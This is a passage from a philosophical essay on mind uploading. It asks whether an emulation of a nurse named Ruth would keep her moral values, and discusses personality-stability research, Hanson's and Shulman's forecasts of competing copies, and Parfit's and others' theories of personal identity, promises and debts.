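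Hanson thought that an upload with a million copies would try hard to differ from them, even in its values. He supported this by claiming that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart. This is weak support, because the Minnesota study of twins reared apart found that the two kinds of pair had about equally similar personalities.

An upload could also learn how it might change by looking at a copy that had been running for longer. If it were considering a job caring for patients, it could look at a copy that had done the job for fifty years, and might find that the copy no longer sat with dying patients. It could then decide whether it minded becoming like that. People can't do this, and they are poor at predicting how they will change.

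### How much people change in an ordinary life

Psychologists measure stability by testing the same people years apart and correlating the results. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 such studies of personality in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 around age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Ruth is sixty, which puts her in the most stable group.

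Personality traits such as conscientiousness overlap with moral values but are not the same thing. Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed 270 young Italians from age 20 to 28 and asked how much they cared about values such as achievement, tradition and the welfare of others. Those who cared more than their peers about one of these at the start usually still did at the end, although the group's average ratings of some values changed.

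New surroundings can change people's views much faster. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College, a politically liberal women's college in Vermont. Most came from conservative families. In the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 15 per cent of third- and fourth-year students. When Newcomb traced many of the women in the early 1960s, most were still liberal, and they had tended to choose husbands and friends who shared their politics.

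Much of the stability of adult values may therefore come from people staying among others who agree with them. An upload in its first year would be more like a Bennington student than a long-settled adult, because it would have lost its old surroundings and not yet chosen new ones.

People also underestimate how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform today.

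To test whether the older people were exaggerating how much they had changed, the researchers compared their results with a survey that had measured the personalities of several thousand Americans twice, about ten years apart. The remembered changes were about the right size, but the predicted ones were too small. The researchers checked only personality this way, not values, so the finding about values is less certain.

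If Ruth says before her scan that she will never change her mind about deceiving patients, there is some reason to doubt her prediction. Her forty years of holding the view are better evidence that it will last, but she held it as a human nurse among human patients, and her upload will not have that life.

### Opposite forecasts from one figure

No study can follow a person for longer than a human life, so we can only predict an upload's values after a century by extrapolating. Suppose people's scores on a values test correlate 0.7 (an invented figure) with their scores ten years later.

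One possibility is that change compounds. Each decade keeps 0.7 of whatever correlation was left, and after *t* years the correlation with the starting values is:

*r*(*t*) = 0.7^(*t*/10)

After a hundred years this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. Knowing what someone valued at the start would be almost no help in predicting what they valued at the end.

Another possibility is that part of what the test measures never changes. If the permanent part contributes 0.6 and the rest fades, the correlation might be:

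*r*(*t*) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25^(*t*/10)

This also gives 0.7 after ten years, but then it levels off.

| Years of experience | If change compounds | With a permanent part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The two forecasts are too close to distinguish in a ten-year study, but they differ widely at forty years, which is within a human lifetime. For adult personality, the permanent part appears to be large. Anusic and Schimmack (2016) fitted a model of this general kind to many longitudinal studies and attributed 83 per cent of the reliable differences between people to stable influences.

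A long-running Scottish study suggests the opposite. Around 1950, teachers rated 1,208 fourteen-year-olds on qualities such as perseverance and conscientiousness. Harris and colleagues (2016) tested 174 of them again at 77 and found no significant correlation with the teachers' ratings. But the later ratings came from the participants themselves and people who knew them, and personality is less settled at fourteen than at sixty, so we can infer little from this result about what Ruth would keep.

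Even a permanent part may last only under human conditions. The people in these studies kept the same bodies, and most stayed in the same country and much the same society. Nobody knows how much of the 83 per cent depends on those conditions.

Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If life as software halved every upload's compassion, the uploads would keep the same ranking, and the correlation between their compassion before and after would be 1.

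*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could make a society's values permanent, points out that error correction could keep a stored mind exactly as it was for millions of years. But a running mind has to learn. The report observes that people seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought spread through the mind, rather than as a separate list of goals. If so, almost anything an upload learned might change what it cared about.

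### Whether the change is loss or learning

Suppose that after a century of experience, Ruth's upload tells comforting lies to frightened patients and thinks Ruth's rule against deception was too strict. This is value drift, which means only that what the upload cares about has changed. It may have stopped respecting its patients, or it may have remembered the night Ruth lied to her dying father that his dog was fine, and rightly concluded that such lies are sometimes acceptable.

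People usually approve of how their values have changed. Few sixty-year-olds want back the opinions they had at twenty, and the upload may feel the same way about Ruth's. This is a reason to worry less about such changes, but a weak one, because people judge a change by the values they have now. Someone who has come to care less about strangers will see less wrong with that, and may remember their younger self as naive. Almost any lasting change will win approval, whether or not it was for the better.

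The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He may have learned something about what the peasants need, or he may have come to like being rich. He would be equally sure of himself in either case, so his wife would have to find out what changed his mind.

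The same goes for Ruth's upload. It has a reason it could give to Ruth if it changed its mind because it met patients whom the truth had harmed, but not if it changed because honest conversations took longer and its employer paid per patient.

Someone could save a copy of an upload on its first day and later ask it about changes in the upload's values, a test that the nobleman's wife lacked. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests consulting preserved minds about new situations. It also suggests waking several copies and presenting the facts to each differently, so that the answer depends less on the presentation. The change would look like learning if several first-day copies of Ruth heard what the older upload had learned and all came to agree with it, and like loss if they were horrified.

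The test can fail in two ways. Some lessons may be impossible to teach in a briefing, and probably no one could have argued Ruth at twenty into what she later learned by sitting with the dying. A briefing long enough to convey a century of experience might also change the listener in the same way the century did.

Drift would be less worrying if enough reflection led all minds to the same moral view, since a change in values might then be a step towards it. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that if some form of moral realism is true, meaning that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up behaving alike, whatever values they started with. It also allows that most humans might eventually reach fairly similar ideas about what is good. But it mainly argues that a civilisation with advanced AI could settle permanently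 into any of a wide variety of values.

People who reflect on morality for a living still disagree about it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, roughly a third favoured each of the three main families of ethical theory, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties or by the virtues they express. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) also found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. If order matters that much, two copies of Ruth could read the same arguments in different orders and end up disagreeing, each confident that it had reached its view through reflection.

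A philosopher's career lasts only about forty years, so this evidence leaves room to hope for agreement after a thousand years, but it is a reason not to plan on it. Even if reflection does lead to agreement, an upload that works twelve-hour days for a century will have spent much less than a century reflecting.

Hanson thinks people's attitudes change mostly because they adapt to new situations, and that they then call the result moral progress. He thinks both "loss" and "learning" are often the wrong description of such changes. He expects uploads on low wages to return to some of the values of farming societies, caring more about honour, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about leisure, travel and variety.

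Hanson asks people not to reject such descendants too quickly. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his comparison with parents who consider disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war. Hanson says they should first ask whether patriotism is one of their core values or an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper. Ruth could ask the same about her upload's lies. She might find that her deeper concern was always that nobody should treat patients like children, and that some of the lies don't treat them that way.

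Doctors have already changed their views in this way, on the very question Ruth cares about. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Doctors were partly adapting to new circumstances, since better treatments had made the news less hopeless and patients had begun to demand their rights. But adaptation explains only why the new view spread, and the doctors who stopped lying could also give good reasons for it. An upload's new opinions need the same scrutiny, because the fact that they suit its circumstances doesn't count for or against them.

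### How a population can change when nobody in it does

Some of the doctors in Oken's generation presumably changed their minds. Others retired, and younger doctors with different training replaced them. Replacement could change a profession's morals completely even if no doctor changed their mind. Replacement is slow among humans because a new doctor takes decades to raise and train, but a new copy of an upload could start work at once.

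Take 100 uploads who are equally good at their jobs. Ten of them are willing to have copies made of themselves for very low pay, and their numbers double in every round of copying. The other 90 hold out for better terms, so their numbers grow by only half in each round. After *n* rounds there are:

willing: 10 × 2ⁿ  others: 90 × 1.5ⁿ

After ten rounds there are 10,240 willing uploads and about 5,190 others. The willing share has risen from 10 per cent to about 66 per cent, and after twenty rounds it is 97 per cent. A pollster would find a large shift in attitudes to work, even though no upload has changed its attitude and the number of reluctant uploads has also grown.

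Smaller advantages take longer to show. If the willing group grew by only 1 per cent more than the others in each round, it would need about 221 rounds to reach half the population, or a little over four years at one round a week.

Copying an upload also copies traits that nobody selected for. If most of the ten willing uploads happened to think cruelty to animals unimportant, that opinion would spread as fast as their attitude to pay. The fewer people there were at the start, the more the later population's morals would depend on this kind of accident.

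### What competition among copies would reward

Hanson explained in 1994 why he expected this sort of selection. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and someone who offers to pay for making a copy of her. The copy would have to earn its own living, so she agrees whenever she thinks its wages would make its life worth living. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes wages down, until they reach the lowest level at which she, or any upload like her, still thinks another copy worth making. Even if most uploads found the idea repellent, a few who did not would be enough for this to happen, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

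The values that spread, which for Hanson include moral convictions, would be those of the few original volunteers most willing to live on very little. Investors would speed up the process by looking for such people and lending them the money to make copies. Once selection had exhausted the differences among the original volunteers, further change would depend on the values of individual uploads drifting. Selection could then spread whichever changes were profitable, including ones that most uploads would have resisted.

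Hanson expected that, over many generations, uploads would stop spending on anything that did not eventually pay for itself. He did not expect the most successful uploads to be as poor as possible, because an upload that made copies recklessly would run out of money, and one that never rested might work badly. He expected uploads to lose much of their fear of death, because a lineage that would risk a copy on a good gamble would outgrow one that refused. He thought the wish for children would be the hardest value to remove, even though a child would be a poor investment when adults were so easy to copy.

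In *The Age of Em*, the process is largely complete. Most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people, whom Hanson compares to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. The copies work very hard, but Hanson also expects them to be more conscientious, agreeable and religious than people are now, because people with these traits are more productive, so competition can reward a virtue when it benefits employers.

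Hospitals would not value all of Ruth's virtues equally. They have good reason to want nurses who report their errors, and her copies might become popular for it. But staying after the shift with dying patients uses computing time that nobody pays for. Suppose half of a hospital's nurses are copies of Ruth and half are copies of a colleague who is just as skilled but leaves on time, and the colleague's copies increase by 5 per cent more in each round. After 50 rounds, Ruth's share has fallen from 50 to 8 per cent, and most patients die alone even though every copy of her still stays with the dying.

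Critics disagree about how far the process would go. A review on Econlib (2016) accepted Hanson's assumptions about the technology but found his reasoning not very rigorous, and asked why the uploads would not mostly be copies of the most robot-like people. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* doubted that selection would need to be so extreme. If many people would accept low wages for their copies, employers could choose among them without looking for zealots. The example of the 100 uploads supports the commenter, since selection could change little if 90 were willing at the start. The risk to morality therefore depends partly on how common the profitable traits already are, and nobody has surveyed people about this.

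Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition could change uploads. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to standard software that does each task better, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, minds survive, but those that spend time on humour, art or play lose out to those that only work. Bostrom suggests that people may enjoy some of these activities because their ancestors used them to show off the health and intelligence needed to do them well. Minds that could prove their abilities by letting others inspect them would not need dancing for this purpose. He argues more broadly that evolution has produced things worth valuing, but nothing guarantees that it will keep doing so.

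Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He calls these groups superorganisms. Human workers get tired and bored, so their best hours are much more productive than their average ones. A superorganism could save an upload at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. Uploads that cared about their own survival would refuse to work this way or try to escape.

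Because wages would be close to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid everyone else for computers, and uploads that depended on their wages could no longer afford to run. Governments might forbid the practice, but a country that allowed it could grow so fast that others would have to allow it too or fall under its influence. Shulman also imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who value their own lives would consider that a catastrophe, but a superorganism could regard the loss as ordinary turnover and replace the dead from saved copies.

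His superorganisms would have almost no value drift, because each copy would end before its experiences could change it. A population might therefore keep the same values for centuries, though very few of the people originally scanned might have shared them.

Hanson replied to this argument in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that species and human organisations achieve a lot of loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Copies that adapt to different jobs will come to want different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A lineage that keeps restarting the same saved mind loses most of that learning. Ordinary contracts could secure most of the benefits anyway, since an upload can agree before copying that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its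 hardware.

Hanson's reply is persuasive about size, but it gives less reason to expect that uploads would keep ordinary human attitudes to death. His contracts also favour people who can accept such terms calmly, though he thinks much less selection would be needed. Ruth might never sign one, because she has spent too many nights with the dying to treat death as a contract term, and there would be few copies of her in either economy.

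These forecasts all depend on cheap copying, fierce competition and weak regulation. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome he describes, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He also assumes that uploads will arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. If cheaper software did the work instead, there would be little profit in making a million copies of anyone. Ruth's upload would still live through its long century, but it would not have to compete with many copies of more willing minds.

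## Whether the upload is the same person

An upload could keep Ruth's values without being Ruth, and it could be Ruth without keeping her values. Ordinary life already supplies all four combinations:

| | Same values | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| **Same person** | Ruth before and after a night's sleep | A student who arrives at Bennington a conservative and leaves a liberal |
| **Different person** | Two nurses who agree on every moral question | Ruth and the colleague who goes home while a patient dies alone |

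A test of fidelity can show whether an upload has kept the original person's moral views, but not whether it is the same person, because two different people can agree about everything.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses billiard balls to distinguish qualitative from numerical identity. Two white balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. A white ball painted red looks different but is still the same ball. Ruth's fear of dying in the scanner concerns numerical identity. She might accept that uploading will change her, as marriage or illness could, provided she is the one who wakes up.

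Nobody has uploaded a person, so philosophers test their theories on imaginary machines. The American philosopher W. V. Quine distrusted this method. He thought people had shaped their words to fit past needs, so they may not be able to use those words to settle questions about cases so unlike any they have met. Parfit replies that most people react strongly to such stories and that their reactions reveal what they believe about themselves, though he thinks some of those beliefs are false.

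### Continuity of mind

John Locke proposed in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. This can't be literally right, because Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt one morning, though he had certainly done so. He repairs the theory with chains of memory. Ruth may remember nothing of a particular Tuesday in her twenties, but on Wednesday she remembered some of it, on Thursday she remembered some of Wednesday, and so on up to today.

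Memory is only one kind of link. Ruth is also linked to her earlier self when she carries out an intention she formed yesterday, or still has a belief, desire or trait that she had then. Parfit calls these direct links psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if a person keeps, from one day to the next, at least half as many links as nearly every actual person does. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

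The theory uses chains of strong connectedness because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness alone is not. Ruth is strongly connected to herself yesterday, and that earlier Ruth was strongly connected to herself the day before. Ruth now has few direct links to the student nurse she was at twenty, but she is continuous with her through the chain of these day-to-day connections.

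A person can therefore lose her values and still exist. Suppose the values of Ruth's upload drift slightly each day for a century, until it lies to patients without guilt. Its mind each day is strongly connected to its mind the next, so the upload at the end is the same person as at the start. Even if the scan suddenly removed Ruth's compassion, more than half of the psychological connections might remain, since the upload could still have her memories, skills and plans. Parfit wrote that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character".

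Whether the upload is Ruth when it starts depends on what may cause the continuity. On the narrow version of the theory, the cause must be the normal one, which includes the continued existence of her brain, so a program can't be Ruth. On the wide version, any reliable cause will do, and on the widest version, any cause will. Parfit defends the wider versions with an analogy to artificial eyes. If a lens and a small computer gave a blind man the same visual experiences as working eyes would, Parfit argues, this would be just as good as sight, even if someone insisted that the man wasn't really seeing.

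Gap-filling is a problem for the wide version, and comparing the upload's behaviour with Ruth's would not reveal it. Suppose the engineers set the upload's level of patience to the average of other brains, and that average happens to match Ruth's level. The upload would have been just as patient if Ruth had been short-tempered, so her patience did not cause its patience and that link is missing. Parfit gives a similar example about memory. A climber's friend shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked out, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember the shout, but he only remembers being told about it.

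Parfit's best-known case isolates the question of cause. He presses a button, and a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body and sends the information to Mars by radio. A second machine then builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has Parfit's cut from shaving. On the wide version, this teletransporter is a fast way to travel, but on the narrow version it kills everyone who uses it. Chalmers points out that uploading preserves less than teletransportation, because it keeps the brain's functional organisation but not its material or physical structure. Someone who thinks the traveller dies is therefore unlikely to think that Ruth survives as a program.

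### The living animal

Other philosophers think a person is something physical. Eric Olson, the best-known defender of one such view, argues that each of us is a human animal. A human animal is sitting in Ruth's chair, and it has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ruth were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair. Olson concludes that she is the animal.

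*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a Uehiro Centre post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes a hypothetical dying patient who transfers his consciousness to an artificial system before his body is buried. If he was a human organism, he died of his illness, however closely the system's thoughts resemble his. Even an upload with all his moral views would not be him, because an animal can't move into a computer. By the same reasoning, a man whose dementia has destroyed his honesty is still the same person, because he is the same animal.

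The usual objection to Olson's view involves brain transplants. Suppose surgeons move Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does her thinking and remembering, into another woman's empty skull. The patient who wakes up asks for Ruth's daughter. Most people would say that Ruth now has a new body, but Olson has to say that she stayed behind in the old one, which may still be breathing. A theory that identifies people by their brains avoids this result. Parfit formulates one in which a person survives only if enough of her brain survives to be the brain of a living person. This theory also implies that Ruth dies if a scanner slices up her brain.

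Olson's view is less damaging to an upload's moral standing than it first appears. He allows that practical matters, such as who should repay a loan, might depend on who has the borrower's mind, even if that is not the animal that borrowed the money. An upload could then have many of Ruth's responsibilities without being Ruth.

### When there are two

Theories that base identity on the mind face a problem if the original survives. Later in Parfit's story, a new scanner records his body without destroying it but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives on Mars for another forty years. The replica talks to him by video link and promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. It seems clear that they are two people, since when one pinches himself, the other feels nothing.

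In one of Parfit's teletransporter cases, a man presses a button and is copied, but his original body survives and is dying. The replica is exactly as continuous with the man who pressed the button as the replicas from his earlier trips were. If the replica and the dying man were both identical to him, they would have to be identical to each other, but they are two people. Parfit therefore adds a no-branching condition, under which a later person is the same as an earlier one only if nobody else is also continuous with the earlier one. On closest-continuer theories, the original person is instead whoever is the best candidate, which is the biological person if she is alive and the upload if she isn't.

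Suppose a fault in the scanner determines whether Ruth's brain survives the procedure. Under both rules, the upload is Ruth if her brain is destroyed and someone else if it survives. The program is the same in both cases, and the upload could not tell from its own mind which had happened. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something so external.

Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, avoids the problem by treating a person as a type that can have many instances. Every copy of *Middlemarch* is the same novel, and burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel. On this view, Ruth and her upload are two instances of one person, and any further uploads would also be instances of her.

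The comparison with a novel is hard to apply because minds, unlike books, keep changing after they are copied. Ruth and her upload will have different thoughts within a minute and perhaps different morals within a decade. If the type covers every detail of Ruth's mind, she stops being an instance of it within hours. If it covers only her general character and memories, someone has to decide how much an upload can change before it becomes an instance of something else. An upload that lost her compassion might count as a badly flawed instance of Ruth or as a different person.

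Parfit's own solution is to deny that identity is what matters. He imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put one half into the body of each of his two brothers. If only one transplant worked, he would survive as that patient, because people can live with half a brain. If both work, he can't be both patients, and it would be arbitrary to pick one, so the best description is that he is neither. But his relation to each patient contains everything that would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed, so it would be irrational to fear a double success as much as death.

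He summarises this in a formula. Let *R* be psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, which for Parfit can be any cause. Let *U* be the fact that *R* holds with only one later person. Personal identity, *PI*, is then:

*PI* = *R* + *U*

Whether *U* holds depends on whether some other person exists, and that person's existence doesn't alter Ruth's relation to her upload. Parfit concludes that nearly all the value of survival comes from *R*. He accepts that *U* can make a small difference, for example because two people who both want to write the same book can't both usefully write it.

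Parfit holds that the question "Will it be me?" can be empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule of the club settles whether the two are the same club, people can know everything that happened and still have no answer. Likewise, when Ruth asks whether she will survive, there may be nothing more for her to learn.

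The physicist Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is less sure that the list of relevant facts is complete. Before anyone knew about genetics, a careful thinker might have said that being a child's father amounted to acting as the father and having others accept it. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many families and courts care about. A future science of consciousness might likewise reveal a further fact about identity, which might give people reason to say that an emulation is not the person whose brain it copies. Kent allows that no discovery could force everyone to accept this, just as many people still think a father is whoever brings up the child.

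Kent's caution is reasonable, but nobody can base a decision on an undiscovered fact. Parfit's view gives Ruth a good reason to care about her values before the scan. *R* includes character and intentions as well as memory, so an upload without her compassion would preserve less of what matters to her even if everyone agreed to call it Ruth.

### Two arguments that cannot both succeed

Chalmers finds the question hard and sets out an argument on each side. He first points out that having the same organisation as the original person doesn't settle whether an upload is that person. If he had a twin who was identical down to the last molecule, the twin would have the same organisation and the same kind of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would die even though the twin survived.

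Chalmers's pessimistic argument starts from non-destructive uploading, where it is natural to say that the surviving biological person, BioDave, is the original Dave and the upload, DigiDave, is not. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, destroying the brain can hardly turn him into Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading is a form of death.

The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading. Engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't seem to replace the person, so:

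Dave = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀

Each person in the series is the same person as the one before, so the last, who is fully artificial, is still Dave. The engineers could then make the replacements over hours, minutes or seconds. There is no obvious speed at which the procedure would begin to kill him, so he should also survive if they replace everything at once.

An optimist can answer the pessimistic argument by following Parfit and treating non-destructive uploading as a division, so that Dave survives as both the original and the upload, DigiDave. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, though it leaves open whether DigiDave has an equal claim to Dave's house. The pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual uploading matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks one by one may remain the same ship, whereas a replica built from scratch in another dock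 is a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading and would choose it for himself.

Gradual uploading has the best claim to preserve the person, but it could still change what Ruth cares about. Suppose the replacement parts are slightly faulty, and each of the 100 steps weakens her compassion by 1 per cent. She would finish with 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of it. Ruth wouldn't seem to disappear in any single month, so the argument that she survived would apply almost as well to this procedure as to a perfect one.

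### Whom families recognise

Ordinary people give moral character a larger role than these theories do. In five experiments by *Strohminger and Nichols (2014)*, people judged how much losing or changing various traits would affect who someone was. For example, they said whether a man was still the same person after an accident erased all his earlier memories but left his thinking and behavior unchanged. Across the experiments, people treated moral traits such as honesty and empathy as the most essential. Memory came next, especially emotional memory and memory of one's own life, while perception mattered about as little as physical traits. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's online list of replications, lists one successful repeat of the research, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and no others.

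Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real changes. They recruited 248 people through online support groups for the friends and families of patients with three diseases. Seventy-six described someone with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 114 described someone with Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory. The remaining 58 served as a comparison group and described someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control. About three-quarters of the participants were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

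Participants rated the patient's symptoms and said how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since the disease began. The researchers used the 15 traits most closely related to morality to measure moral change, and the 15 least related to measure change in the rest of personality. Four questions asked whether the patient still seemed to be the same person, and a fifth asked about everyday functioning. The average answers were:

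| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How far has the illness impaired daily functioning? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

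The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so severity alone can't explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed most like strangers. The researchers then estimated the separate effect of each kind of change across all three groups. Moral change was by far the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73, which means that between two patients who were otherwise alike, one standard deviation more moral change predicted 0.73 standard deviations more change in perceived identity. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss, depression, difficulty with movement and changes in non-moral personality had no measurable effect.

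If families judge uploads in the same way, Ruth's daughter might accept an upload of her mother that had forgotten several childhood holidays, but not one that remembered them all and no longer cared whether its patients were frightened.

The study has ordinary weaknesses. The participants were volunteers from support groups, and the same person rated both the patient's morals and identity. A wife who already felt that her husband had gone might have judged his honesty more harshly for that reason. In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raised a more basic objection, that this line of research confuses identity with similarity. Someone who calls her husband a stranger usually means that he has changed a great deal. She doesn't think that her husband has died and that she is visiting another man.

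### Changes for the worse

The families were mostly describing moral decline, since dementia seldom improves a person's character. Their answers may therefore show that people judge someone to be a different person when that person's morals get worse, rather than whenever they change. The philosopher Kevin Tobia tested this in 2015 with stories based on Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel, and others about a cruel man who became kind. The first group was more inclined to say that the man was no longer the same person.

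One likely explanation is that people think everyone is good deep down. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) cite experiments in which adults described another person's "true self" as morally good. If so, people would think that someone who becomes cruel has lost his true self, and that someone who becomes kind has regained it.

Some evidence suggests that moral improvements can also threaten identity, at least when people consider their own. In *the self is moral*, a blog post about Strohminger's research, Levine reports that people said they would refuse an imaginary pill to improve their moral character because taking it would mean abandoning themselves. But refusing an imaginary pill has no real consequences, and people may prefer to believe that they don't need one. On the whole, the evidence suggests that any kind of moral change can affect judgements of identity, and that deterioration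 affects them more.

This bias would distort any test that relied on friends and relatives to recognise an upload. Suppose gap-filling made Ruth's upload less conscientious and a selfish man's upload more generous, by the same amount. Ruth's daughter would say her mother was gone, while the man's family might say he was finally himself.

### Why "she would keep her values" can be true by definition

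If moral character is part of what makes someone the same person, it is partly circular to infer an upload's character from its identity. People sometimes reason, for example, that an upload of Ruth would not deceive a patient for money because it would be Ruth, and Ruth would never do that. But they would have to know that the upload has Ruth's character before concluding that it is Ruth.

A company might guarantee that "the person who wakes up will be you, with your values". If an upload then woke up without the original's conscience and her family complained, the company could reply that the person who woke up was not their mother, so the guarantee has never failed for anyone who survived. Because the company counts an upload as the same person only if it keeps the original's values, the guarantee can't fail, so customers can't learn from it how likely their values are to survive.

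How circular the reasoning is depends on the theory of personal identity. On Olson's theory it isn't circular, because being the same animal doesn't depend on moral character. But the claim that the same person would keep her values is then often false, as cases of dementia show. On Parfit's theory the reasoning is partly circular, because character supplies some of the psychological links, along with memories and intentions. It would be fully circular on a theory that made moral character the whole of identity, but that theory would also have to treat two nurses with the same character as one person.

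Describing the upload without the word "same" avoids this problem. Engineers can say how it was made and how its moral judgments and behavior compare with Ruth's, and her daughter can decide whether to call it her mother. Whatever she decides, a close match would be evidence about the upload's values.

### Promises that outlive the person who made them

The young Russian in Parfit's example used a circular definition of this kind. He had given his land to the peasants and made his wife promise never to let him take it back. He told her that his ideals were essential to him and that if he lost them, she should think that he had ceased to exist. By that definition he could never abandon his ideals, but a middle-aged man with his name and memories could still ask for the land back.

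Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. If a general orders an attack and tells his troops to ignore any later order to stop, they should still retreat when he tells them to. Parfit thinks the wife can reasonably see her case differently. She made her promise to the young man, and she may regard her husband as a later self who cannot release her from it. Her promise would then be like one made to a friend who has died.

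Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same reasoning undermines the young man's gift. Parfit accepts that people can plausibly claim to bind only themselves. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance. The wife has also had some twenty years to become a different self, so she may no longer be bound by her promise, or even by her marriage vows. Beck concludes that nobody who thought this way could sincerely make a long-term promise.

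This is a good objection to treating an earlier self as a separate person only when it suits one side. Parfit could reply that connectedness comes in degrees, so old promises weaken without disappearing. Beck anticipates this and observes that the husband's power to release his wife would then have weakened in the same way, which leaves her with no clear answer.

Ruth might make a similar request. Before the scan, she asks her daughter to promise never to let engineers remove the upload's guilt, even if it begs her to. After fifty years of experience, the upload does beg her. If the upload is Ruth, it can release her daughter from the promise, unless its judgement is impaired. If it is someone else, Ruth had no right to decide what should happen in another person's mind. Either way, the promise alone doesn't justify a refusal. Her daughter would need another reason, such as the danger an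 upload without guilt would pose to patients.

An upload's duty to keep the promises Ruth made to others depends more on which theory is true. Suppose she borrowed £10,000 from a friend a month before a destructive scan. If the upload is Ruth, it owes the money. If it isn't, it will still remember shaking hands on the loan and feel bound to repay it, but that feeling could be mistaken. A simpler reason for it to pay is that if it has taken over Ruth's savings, it should take over her debts too, just as a dead person's estate must pay creditors before heirs receive anything. This reason holds whichever theory of identity is true, but only up to the value of the savings.

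If there are two uploads, the friend should get back £10,000, not £20,000. It seems fairest to let her ask either upload for the full amount and leave them to divide the repayment, since she did not agree to the copying and shouldn't have to chase two debtors. Similarly, if Ruth promised to perform a task, once one upload has done it, the other is free of the promise. But a promise to refrain from something binds every copy. If Ruth promised a patient to keep his diagnosis secret, a single careless copy could betray him.

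Parfit foresaw that copies might quarrel over who should do an unpleasant duty. He imagined dividing into two people while torn between a duty and a wish to elope. Both resulting people would want to elope, so they would compete to do it, and the loser might grudgingly do the duty.

### Inherited guilt

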